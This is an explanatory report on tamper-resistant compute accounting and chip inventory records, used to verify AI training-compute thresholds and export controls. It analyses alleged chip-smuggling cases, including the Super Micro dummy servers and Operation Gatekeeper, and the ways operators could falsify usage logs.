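# Tamper-Resistant Compute Accounting and Hardware Inventory Integrity at AI Developers and Cloud Providers

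## What compute and hardware records contain, and who keeps them

Compute accounting means adding up the declared uses of a set of AI chips and comparing the total with the work those chips could have done. Hardware inventory means knowing which chips an organisation holds, where they are and what condition they are in. Both rely on records that AI developers and cloud providers already keep for business reasons, such as paying suppliers, billing customers and replacing broken parts. The chips are accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs. An operator, the company that runs the chips and produces the records, may hold a very large number of accelerators. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that xAI's cluster in Memphis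 was the first to reach 100,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators, in July 2024.

People outside these companies now want the records for other purposes. The European Union sets duties for AI models according to how much computation was used to train them. The United States licenses exports of advanced chips, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the licences, needs to know whether the chips stayed where the licence allows. Governments may one day also agree on limits to AI development, and each would then want evidence that the others were complying. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, proposals for verifying such limits centre on chips because advanced AI needs them in large numbers, they are physical objects that inspectors can count and governments can restrict, and few companies make or own them. The Board adds that self-reporting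 does not replace external oversight. However, a verifier, meaning any party outside the operator that checks its records, still has to start from documents that the operator largely wrote.

### One accelerator from factory to disposal

An AI chip's records start at the factory, where the manufacturer gives the chip a serial number. Modern AI chips also contain a unique cryptographic key, which the chip can use to sign a statement about its identity, called an attestation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how chips then reach buyers through Nvidia itself, through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and through a few large distributors that supply a much more scattered network of resellers.

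Each sale and shipment creates records. The buyer issues a purchase order and the seller issues a commercial invoice. Before the goods leave, a US exporter files the shipment details electronically with the government and receives a transaction number as proof. The carrier issues an air waybill or bill of lading listing the contents and the parties, and its logistics system records tracking data. On delivery, warehouse staff write a receiving report and check the quantity against the shipping manifest. BIS can add up an exporter's shipments to a customer, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that the total doesn't show the stock on site today, because all these records describe movements.

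The owner's asset register lists the hardware on site by serial number, location and status. Data-centre staff create an entry when they install a chip, and they should update it whenever the chip moves, fails or leaves the site.

Once the chip is running, software produces most of the records. A scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, logs which customer or team received which machines and for how long. The billing system converts these allocations into accelerator-hours. One accelerator-hour is one chip allocated for one hour, whether or not it is busy, so a customer who reserves 1,000 chips for 30 days and leaves them idle still accumulates 720,000 accelerator-hours. Device telemetry, the stream of measurements from the hardware itself, distinguishes idle chips from busy ones. It covers how heavily the arithmetic units are used, how fast data moves in and out of memory, how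 much power a machine draws and how much traffic passes between machines. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, interviewed six commercial providers and concluded that providers often already collect such measurements to optimise their services.

Chips also break. In a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, staff at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States physically replaced about 0.45 per cent of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would need about 450 replacements a year. Each replacement should leave a repair and return record that links the failed chip's serial number to its successor's and shows where the failed chip went. When the owner disposes of a chip, they mark it as scrapped, sold or returned, ideally with a receipt from whoever took it. Without a receipt, the only evidence that a chip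 was scrapped is the word of the person who made the entry.

The records differ a good deal in who can write to them, and in whether anyone outside the operator holds a matching document.

| Record | Who can write to it | Who outside the operator usually holds a match |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping papers | Seller, exporter, carrier, receiving warehouse | Carrier, customs authorities, trading partner |
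| Asset register | The owner's data-centre and inventory staff | Nobody |
| Repair and return record | Technicians, manufacturer or repair firm | Manufacturer or repair firm |
| Scheduler log | Scheduling software and its administrators | Nobody, unless the customer keeps its own log |
| Billing record | Billing software, its administrators, finance staff | The customer, on its invoice |
| Device telemetry | Chip firmware, monitoring software and its administrators | Nobody, unless the customer runs its own monitoring |
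| Disposal record | The owner's staff, buyer or recycler | Buyer or recycler |

A false entry in a scheduler log may be harder to detect than a false quantity on a shipping document, because the log may have to match only other systems run by the same company, rather than records held by a carrier, a customs office and a trading partner. Detection is somewhat easier when a developer rents its chips, because the customer and the cloud provider each have a record of the bill. Erben and colleagues caution that this helps less when the two are closely integrated or belong to the same company.

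Heim and colleagues judge that customers can fake much of the identity information they supply and can reshape their workloads to confuse telemetry, probably with some loss of performance, but would find it very hard or impossible to change billing data. This assessment does not cover the provider's own administrators, who run the billing system. No major provider publishes exactly how it allocates, measures and invoices usage, so outsiders have little basis for judging what its staff could change.

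A regulator may also see much less than the operator holds. Erben and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, which makes chip-by-chip logs unwieldy. They suggest that regulators consider accepting average participation and utilization, along with the total run time. That is a sensible way to limit the workload, but it removes the detail an auditor would need to trace an average back to particular machines.

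### From records to a quantity of compute

Regulators measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the computation done, while FLOP per second measures capacity. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula by which a cloud provider would turn its records into a total:

compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators

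Utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a workload achieves. It stays well below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for the results of earlier steps. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for training language models at 20 to 60 per cent. Of the four factors, the peak rate comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, utilization from telemetry, and the active seconds and number of accelerators from the scheduler log. The asset register should confirm the number of accelerators.

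Take an operator with 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, which is close to the H100's rate for 16-bit numbers. They run at 40 per cent utilization for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds:

10^15 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 × 100,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

The scheduler log for that month would show 72 million accelerator-hours. The FLOP total is less certain because it depends on utilization. At 20 per cent utilization, those hours yield about 0.52 × 10^26 FLOP, and at 60 per cent about 1.56 × 10^26. The peak rate also depends on the number format. Arithmetic on 8-bit numbers typically runs twice as fast as on 16-bit numbers, so the operator has to state which format it used. Heim and colleagues distinguish theoretical estimates, which combine the allocated hardware with an assumed utilization, from empirical ones, which use measurements from the machines. A theoretical estimate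 needs only billing data, but it is mainly useful as an upper limit on how much computation a customer could have run.

Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, as Erben and colleagues quote it, presumes that a general-purpose AI model has high-impact capabilities, and so could pose a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The 100,000 chips in the example would pass that threshold in just under three days, and about 9,650 of them, fewer than a tenth, would reach it in 30 days. An inventory accurate to within 10 per cent could therefore still omit enough chips to train an undeclared model above the threshold.

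However, the threshold applies to a single model, while the fleet total covers everything the chips did, including answering users' requests with existing models, so somebody has to divide the total among uses. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose models explain which operations count towards a model's training compute. If a developer generates 100 samples of non-public synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the operations behind all 100 count. Operations used to test the finished model need not count, nor do those used in failed experiments whose results the developer discarded. The arithmetic on the chip can look much the same whether or not the operations count, so the division depends on labels that the developer supplies. Erben and colleagues make the related point that measuring hardware usage captures the total compute but cannot show which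 technique used which operations.

The Commission also accepts an estimate based on the model's design. For a typical language model, this is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a fragment of training text). For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues obtain 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with this method and 4.06 × 10^25 with a more detailed calculation. Whichever method developers choose, the Commission asks for their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure, and expects them to document their assumptions. The margin allows for honest uncertainty, since a developer may have to estimate before training ends. But when several factors are multiplied together, small errors in the same direction add up quickly. If utilization, active seconds and the number of chips are each 8 per cent too low, the true total is 28 per cent above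 the reported one, just inside the margin.

### Accuracy, completeness and integrity

A record is accurate if its entries are true, and complete if nothing is missing. It has integrity if the entries have not changed since someone wrote them. A verifier needs all three properties, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Erben and colleagues treat accuracy and completeness as separate problems in compliance with the AI Act. A developer may declare a training run but understate its compute, or may not declare the run at all. If the run is declared, the regulator can test the reported figure, for instance by comparing an estimate based on hardware usage with one based on the model's design. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, but Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. They concede that this comparison would not detect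 fraudulent reporting, because the developer supplies the inputs to both estimates. If the run is undeclared, the regulator has no figure to test and must instead look for companies that own or rent enough chips to have carried it out.

Integrity is the property people most easily mistake for overall trustworthiness. Suppose the operator in the example uses 10,000 of its chips for a 30-day training run at the usual 40 per cent utilization, and an administrator records the time as maintenance. The log then goes into storage that nobody can edit. Years later, every entry is exactly as the administrator wrote it, so the log has perfect integrity. It is even complete, in that it has an entry for every chip and every hour. But the false maintenance entries hide about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP of training, enough to cross the EU threshold.

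Cryptographic logs make later changes detectable, but they cannot make the original entry true or supply an entry that nobody wrote. They still help a verifier when an administrator falsely records a run as a month of maintenance, because the administrator cannot replace that entry undetected if an electricity bill later contradicts it. An operator who never logs a run breaks the record's completeness but not its integrity, while one who deletes a true entry afterwards breaks both.

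Protection against alteration comes in degrees. A tamper-evident record or device can be altered, but alteration leaves a detectable trace. For example, a thief can cut a numbered seal on a shipping crate but cannot easily make it whole again. Tamper-resistant design makes alteration difficult as well as likely to be noticed, for example by keeping a signing key inside a chip, where an attacker would need skill and equipment to reach it. Tamper-proof would mean that nobody could alter the record or device. People use this last term loosely, and Avellar and Grunewald apply it to the surveillance cameras of nuclear inspectors, but engineers cannot safely claim that much. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, for instance, doubts that confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that shields code and data during processing, would hold against every state-level attacker. Avellar and Grunewald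 argue that a check can be worth having even if someone can evade it, provided that it makes evasion more expensive.

### Who might deceive whom

The protection a record needs depends on who has a reason to falsify it. An insider is someone whose authorised access lets them take, use or misreport what they are trusted with. A technician who steals accelerators and records them as scrapped deceives the employer, as does an engineer who runs a private job on company chips and books it to a company project. Because the employer is the victim in these cases, it has a strong reason to help an investigation. It can open its buildings to auditors, compare its own databases and take write access away from the people who handle the hardware.

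A company's internal controls don't help when the company itself is deceiving the verifier, because an employee who falsifies a log may be following instructions. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring large training runs, models the operator as a "covert adversary", a party that may gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. The proposal is meant for both domestic regulation and international agreements, and in the international case the deceiver may be a government with its own hackers.

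Whether someone falsifies records to show too few chips or too many also depends on their motive. An operator under a limit on training wants to understate its chips or their use, so Shavit's scheme tracks chips through the supply chain to prevent owners from claiming fewer than they bought. A thief inside the company, or a buyer who has moved licensed chips to a forbidden country, wants the register to keep showing chips that are gone. An audit that looks only for missing hardware or only for hidden hardware will not find the other.

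Collusion between a custodian and outsiders is harder to catch than deception by either alone. A custodian is any person or organisation with physical control of the hardware or write access to its records. If a warehouse manager and a recycler agree to certify the destruction of chips they have sold, the owner's disposal record will match the recycler's receipt, so comparing the two will not reveal the sale. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with Super Micro, one of them an executive, conspired to smuggle chips to China. Non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers allegedly replaced the missing servers for an inspection, so even a site visit could appear to confirm the paperwork.

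## How hardware records are falsified: existence, identity and location

A line in an asset register contains three claims about a piece of hardware. The existence claim is that the item is real and works. The identity claim is that it is the stated model and has the stated serial number. The location claim is that it is in the recorded location. Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true, so an inspector who reads a label on a rack does not necessarily verify all three.

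A register may still list an accelerator as in service months after it burned out. If the chip remains in its slot with the correct label, its recorded identity and location are accurate, but the existence claim is false for the purpose of counting compute because the chip does no work. A register can also list a working chip as dead. If a slot holds a working accelerator of an older model labelled as a newer one, only the identity claim is false.

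Hardware records can give a false location. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that federal prosecutors allege Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, told chip manufacturers that his customers were in Malaysia and Singapore. One purchase order covered 27 servers with Nvidia H100 chips, for about $7.6 million, and a packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China. The servers existed and matched the model on the invoice, so if the allegation is right, only their stated location was false.

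Existence, identity and location also need different evidence. Counting boxes shows only that something is there. The easier a label is to move or copy, the weaker it is as evidence of identity. An attestation signed by the chip itself is much stronger evidence of identity, but the chip has to be switched on to sign it, and the signature alone does not show which building the chip is in.

### Super Micro and the dummy servers

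In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to send servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company, to China without the required US licence. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and ran its business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment refers only to a "U.S. Manufacturer", but *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* notes that Super Micro has acknowledged the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor. The company is not a defendant, and its chief executive, Charles Liang, argues that the men deceived it too.

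The alleged scheme depended on a pass-through buyer, a company that orders in its own name for somebody else. According to the Department of Justice's March 2026 press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth of these servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

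Much of the paperwork in such an arrangement can be accurate. A real company ordered real servers and took delivery of them, so an auditor who compared the purchase orders with the delivery receipts could have found a perfect match. The allegedly false claims were about who would use the servers and where they would stay. Testing those claims requires asking whether the buyer has any plausible use for the goods. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* summarises a separate prosecution in Tampa, in which the alleged buyer of Nvidia chips was Janford Realtor, a company that prosecutors say had never completed a real-estate deal.

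Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments to Company-1 on hold and began audits as its purchases grew, according to the account of the indictment in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly managed the auditors' access together with Company-1's executives, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. If the allegations are true, the compliance staff were suspicious enough to stop shipments, but more senior people could get the shipments moving again. A comment quoted in Fortune (2026), that the compliance function apparently did not detect the scheme, would then be a little unfair to the staff.

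In August 2025 the company audited a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. EconoTimes reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the machines on display were non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. One auditor never saw the staged servers in person. KION, a Californian broadcaster, citing the indictment, reports that this auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by the pass-through company, and that Sun, one of the alleged conspirators, supplied photographs and videos of the staged servers.

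A wrong count of this size could involve enough computing power to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 17 days. This estimate assumes that each of the 2,107 servers holds eight accelerators, as servers of this class usually do, and that all 16,856 accelerators run at the H100's rate and 40 per cent utilization. The actual machines may have been faster, since the indictment also mentions Nvidia's newer B200. At the price in the Lui case, about $281,000 per server, the servers would cost nearly $600 million.

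The US Department of Commerce planned its own visit for December 2025, a post-shipment verification in which officials check that exported goods are still with the declared recipient. According to EconoTimes, a recording made on 18 December, the eve of the inspection, captured Sun and others changing serial-number stickers. The Department of Justice says that Sun and another broker moved labels on the dummy servers and their boxes. Sun then allegedly answered the officials' questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer.

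Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* states that the stickers came off the real servers, while the Department of Justice's press release does not give their origin. Original stickers and good copies with the right numbers would both match a manufacturer's list of serial numbers, so a match would tell an inspector only that somebody had put the expected number on the box.

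The August audit produced a count that prosecutors say was false, but the Commerce officials who inspected in December may not have been deceived. The Department of Justice describes the December staging only as an attempt to pass their inspection. The department also does not explain in its press release what first drew investigators' attention. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparation of the dummies, but investigators may have obtained the footage only after they suspected a diversion.

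In either inspection, the inspectors could have told servers from replicas by switching on a sample of machines and giving them work to do. Even careful counting and label-reading could not do this. The section on inspection discusses the test further.

Sun, the only one of the three men to have admitted anything, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. The Indian Express reports that his plea covers four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. EconoTimes, which dates the plea agreement to 12 November, reports that he must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and that the court will sentence him on 8 September 2027. The plea establishes his guilt on those counts, but it does not prove every detail in the indictment or anything against the other two men.

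Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Tom's Hardware gave a trial date of 2 November 2026, but EconoTimes reported on 1 December that he was due in court on 3 May 2027. The later report suggests a postponement, though it did not specify that the trial would start then. Chang remains at large, and prosecutors believe he is living in Taiwan.

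### The Keelung servers

In a Taiwanese case, an inspection of the declared site reportedly cleared an order for 130 servers, even though the site could not have run that many. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people over the order, which was for servers built around Nvidia's B300 chip. The prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers entered China, EconoTimes reports. Customs officers reportedly stopped the other 56.

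If that is right, the inspection was too narrow. An inspector can confirm that a building exists, that the buyer occupies it and that it contains some racks, and still learn very little about whether 130 servers will operate there. If each server draws 14 kilowatts, a reasonable assumption for a machine with eight recent accelerators, the full order would need about 1.8 megawatts, excluding cooling. A site with a 200-kilowatt supply could run at most 14 of the servers. An inspector could calculate this from the electricity contract and the server's data sheet before the seller shipped anything. The false leases in the Super Micro case were allegedly meant to satisfy a similar question about capacity, so it is safer to get the supply figure from the power company than from the buyer.

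However, this check exposes a diversion only if the declared destination could not hold the hardware. A diverter who declared a large, genuine data centre as the destination would pass easily. The check also tests only what the site could hold on the day of the inspection, whereas the location claim has to stay true for years after delivery.

Customs officers could inspect the servers themselves, but if the figures are correct, 57 per cent of the order had still reached China. A border check catches only what crosses that border while officers are looking, and the seller's records may not show the servers it misses.

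### Relabelled chips in Operation Gatekeeper

Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that worthless objects were passed off as accelerators. Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation that US prosecutors in Houston announced in December 2025, involves accelerators that were allegedly passed off as ordinary parts.

Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and more than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped to pay for the scheme. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that Hao Global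 had been inactive for ten years before it began buying chips, and that Hsu ran it from a vacant office suite. He had also acknowledged in writing that controlled products could not be exported from the United States without a licence.

Hsu travelled to North Carolina in November 2024 to look at his first purchase, worth $10.8 million, and then sent shipping papers that described the chips as "Computer Servers". The chips went to Singapore and then to Hong Kong. Other false descriptions in the case included "adapter modules" and "adapter cards", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). These phrases have some basis, since accelerators go into servers and some look like adapter cards, but a vague category can be enough to keep a shipment from looking like one that needs a licence.

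Prosecutors in the case against Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, say that intermediaries bought Nvidia chips by claiming that the customers were in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers at several US warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with the name SANDKYAN, a company that did not exist, and the export papers called the goods generic computer parts. On this account, the labels and papers misrepresented what the chips were. While the chips were in the warehouses, they existed and presumably worked, and nobody needed to lie about their location.

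Benlin Yuan, who headed the US subsidiary of a Chinese IT company, allegedly helped to recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips for a logistics company in Hong Kong. He also allegedly agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China, and discussed what to say to the authorities after some of the equipment was detained. A customer cannot rely on a false label to know what is in the box, so even the people allegedly moving the chips arranged a physical check.

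Physical checks by the government also exposed the operation. On 24 February 2025 Commerce agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta. CyberScoop describes the goods as GPU baseboards, circuit boards that hold several accelerators, with "incorrect and misclassified shipping information". Covering Katy News reports that on 12 May an undercover agent watched workers relabel chips in a New Jersey warehouse, and that agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips had nevertheless reached China.

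The court had set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial in Houston, The Wire China reports. In what appears to be the same case, a Houston judge ordered prosecutors to disclose White House communications about President Trump's decision to let some Chinese customers buy Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). The judge, Kenneth Hoyt, withdrew that order in mid-June 2026 and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). EconoTimes also reports that a court excluded key evidence in one of five chip-export prosecutions, but does not identify which one. The policy change may matter to a jury, but it would not affect whether the descriptions on shipping documents were false.

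### Which checks failed and what exposed the cases

Hsu admitted his part in the Gatekeeper scheme, and Sun admitted his part in the Super Micro scheme. The other claims in this table are allegations.

| Case | False claim | Custodian who made it possible | Check that failed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Existence, identity and location: replicas stood in for servers already in China | Company-1, which held the servers after delivery, with help from insiders at the manufacturer | Approval of the end user; shipment holds; the August 2025 count | The initial lead is not public; cameras recorded the December staging |
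| Keelung | Location: the declared site was not where 74 servers went | Those who took delivery of the servers | A site inspection that reportedly ignored capacity | Customs reportedly stopped 56 servers |
| Gatekeeper, Hsu | Identity and location: false descriptions and destinations | Hsu, as owner of the buying company | The supplier's written conditions; shipping papers | Commerce agents stopped a shipment in Atlanta |
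| Gatekeeper, Gong and Yuan | Identity: accelerators labelled as SANDKYAN parts | Warehouse operators working for Gong | Buyer declarations; export papers | An undercover agent watched the relabelling |
| Lui | Location: servers for Malaysia and Singapore went to China | Lui, through freight forwarders in both countries | The customer documents given to manufacturers | Prosecutors cite bank records and emails |

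In all five rows, somebody relied on a description supplied by the people who controlled the goods. More documents of the same kind would not have helped much, because the same people could have supplied those too. The evidence that contradicted the descriptions came from elsewhere, including a border stop, an undercover agent and private emails. Such evidence is expensive to gather, and investigators usually collect it only once they suspect something.

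The cases are a poor guide to how often falsification happens, because they include only schemes that were discovered. A scheme with better replicas or more careful emails might not appear in any court record. The cases do show that the amounts can be large. The Super Micro scheme allegedly ran for many months at a company with its own compliance department.

Chips sent to Malaysia or Singapore needed no US licence at the time of the alleged Lui shipments, so an exporter who falsely named one of those countries as the destination avoided a government review before shipment. EconoTimes reports that the Commerce Department announced on 16 November 2026 that advanced chips for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. The new rule adds a review before shipment, but the reviewers will still depend partly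 on what buyers declare about the end user. Company-1's declarations allegedly satisfied a manufacturer for more than a year.

### Hardware inside a developer's own data centre

All these cases involve hardware that somebody sold and shipped. One of the alleged methods, replacing a chip with a replica, would work badly in an AI developer's own data centre, where installed accelerators run jobs around the clock. The scheduler would send the replica work that it could not do, and the monitoring software would receive no readings from it. To hide the theft, the thief would have to falsify the scheduler log and the telemetry as well as the asset register, and different teams often run these systems. An honest employer that compares the three should notice a missing chip quite quickly.

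That protection largely disappears if the company itself is deceiving a verifier. A developer under a legal limit would also want to hide working machines rather than conceal that machines are missing. Gatekeeper is the closer precedent because it concerns powerful chips allegedly passed off as generic parts. But none of these cases involves a developer concealing accelerators in its own building, so applying them to that situation is extrapolation.

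The alleged use of seniority applies more directly to large AI developers. If Liaw and Chang could use their positions to have the compliance department's holds removed, they did not need to break into its systems. Every large developer has managers who can approve an exception, choose who conducts a stock count or decide which rooms the auditors visit. The section on divided custody considers how to limit that power.

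The warehouse example also applies to AI developers, since they own hardware that is not running. Company-1's servers were supposedly in storage, so nobody would have expected them to produce scheduler logs or telemetry. Much the same is true of a developer's spares, chips under repair, shipments between sites and discarded hardware. Often the only evidence of their condition is an entry by the department that handles them.

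Accelerators in these categories can provide a meaningful amount of compute. Suppose an operator with 100,000 accelerators lists 3 per cent of them as spare, under repair or in transit, but secretly runs all 3,000 at 40 per cent utilization. At the H100's rate, they would reach the EU threshold in about 97 days, even if a verifier had found the other 97,000 installed accelerators in order.

Spares are the closest match to the dummy servers. Operators keep them so that technicians can replace a failed chip without waiting for a delivery. A spare may stay in its box for months, and it cannot sign an attestation while it is switched off. If a thief takes a working spare and leaves a dead chip of the same model in its box, the existence claim becomes false, but the number of boxes stays the same and the loss may go unnoticed until a technician needs the part. An operator that wants to hide capacity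 can more simply falsify the location claim by listing chips as spares in a storeroom while running them in a building that the verifier does not know about.

Repairs mainly weaken the identity claim. A register that lists only the serial number on the server's case will not change when a technician replaces the board inside, even if the new board carries different accelerators. The shipment stopped in Atlanta consisted of baseboards, so these boards are sometimes shipped separately from servers. A manufacturer may also send back a different unit instead of repairing the old one, so a change of serial number can be normal. A false entry in the repair record can make an extra chip look like a replacement, or make a working chip look like a failed one that went back to the factory. Ordinary failure rates make these false entries somewhat harder to detect, as the section on material balances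 explains.

Transit is better documented between companies than within one. Investigators in the Lui case could quote a packing list, but when an operator moves accelerators between its own buildings in its own vehicle, there may be no outside record at all. During the move, the chips can appear on both sites' registers or on neither. An auditor who visits the buildings on different days could also count the same chips twice. A shipment listed as "in transit" for several weeks between two nearby sites is worth querying, though an operator could avoid suspicion by keeping its false transit entries brief.

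Falsely recording a chip as scrapped may be the most useful way to hide it. If an employee marks a working accelerator as scrapped and it leaves the building, the register and the next physical count both fall by one, so the totals still agree. Nobody has to maintain the deception at later inspections, whereas a fake server has to pass every one, which is why the same dummies allegedly had to be shown again to the Commerce Department after the August audit. The best opportunity to catch a false disposal comes before the chip leaves, when a witness independent of the operator could read the identity from the chip itself and watch its destruction.

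## How compute-usage logs are falsified: omission, misattribution and undercounting

An operator can hold exactly the accelerators listed in its asset register and still misreport how they were used. The usage records may omit a job, list it under the wrong customer or purpose, or understate its size. They may also show one large job as several small ones with no apparent connection.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat the search for undeclared chip use as separate from checking declared use. A verifier who re-runs part of every declared job may catch a mislabelled job but will not find an undeclared one.

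| What is wrong | Where the error sits | Who has the access | Record that could contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A job is missing | Scheduler log | Administrators of the scheduler and the machines | Electricity use while the chips were supposedly idle |
| Wrong customer or purpose | Job label, billing account | Whoever submits the job; administrators; finance staff | The named customer's own records; network traffic |
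| Size understated | Run time, chip count or utilization in the compute report | Staff who prepare the report or maintain its formulas | Billed accelerator-hours; the chip's own counters |
| One job recorded as several | Job and account names | The customer; the provider's account staff | Traffic between the machines; ownership records for the accounts |

### Missing, mislabelled and divided jobs

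The operator in the earlier example has 100,000 accelerators, so it has 72 million accelerator-hours to account for in 30 days. Suppose it uses 10,000 of them all month for a training run that never appears in the scheduler log. The log then covers 64.8 million hours, and the chips seem to have been idle for the other 7.2 million. Some idle time is normal, so the gap alone is weak evidence of a hidden run.

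Electricity use is a good second record because a busy machine draws considerably more power than an idle one. At 14 kilowatts per eight-chip server, the 10,000 accelerators would draw about 17.5 megawatts. The power company's meter should register much of that, although it cannot show which machines were running or why. Heim and colleagues caution that power does not rise in proportion to the work done, so meter readings are more useful for contradicting a claim that chips were idle than for measuring the job they ran.

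A mislabelled job passes this test. If the operator records the same training run as inference, the log still includes all 72 million hours and is consistent with the chips' activity and power use. A false customer name is riskier for the person who enters it than a false purpose, since a real customer may dispute the invoice, though an internal department may have no reason to check. When the provider and the developer are the same firm or close partners, Heim and colleagues see unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress.

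A verifier can check a job's stated purpose against how the machines behaved. A large training run tends to keep thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little data exchanged with the outside world. Heim and colleagues describe software, trained on such measurements from a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, that told ten model designs apart with 95 per cent accuracy. They doubt that commercial data centres would see the same result. In such studies, researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few hardware configurations, and nobody was trying to fool the software. Even at 95 per cent accuracy, a provider that classified 1,000 large jobs would get about 50 wrong, so a mismatch between label and behaviour is a good reason to question a customer but not enough to support an accusation.

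When a log records one run as several jobs, each entry can be accurate even though the log omits the connection between them. If the 10,000-chip run of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP is recorded as four equal jobs, each entry shows 0.26 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. If all four jobs belong to one account, the provider can add them up. No single run can be larger than the customer's total usage, so a total below the threshold would clear the customer, and a total above it would justify further questions.

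If the four jobs sit in different accounts, the provider first has to discover that one customer controls them all. Traffic between the machines would link jobs that run at the same time but not jobs that run one after another, though somebody still has to move the partly trained model from one job to the next. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers record the rate of computation as well as the total. A customer with access to 10,000 chips can carry out a large run even if each of its jobs is short.

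### Why device telemetry does not settle the matter

Measurements from the chips themselves do not necessarily resolve these disputes. An auditor could compare an accelerator's activity counters with the scheduler log, but the readings reach the auditor through the host, the computer in which the chip is installed, and the operator controls the host.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, write that a user with administrator-level control of the host can reset, forge or suppress these counters, and that even the H100 has no built-in sealed log of its activity. These are premises of their experiments, which look for other signs of use, rather than findings. When the operator is the suspected deceiver, agreement between telemetry and the scheduler log is therefore poor evidence that the log is accurate.

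Telemetry remains useful to an honest employer checking on its own staff, but an outside verifier would need measurements that bypass the host. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests one such method, which a later section covers.

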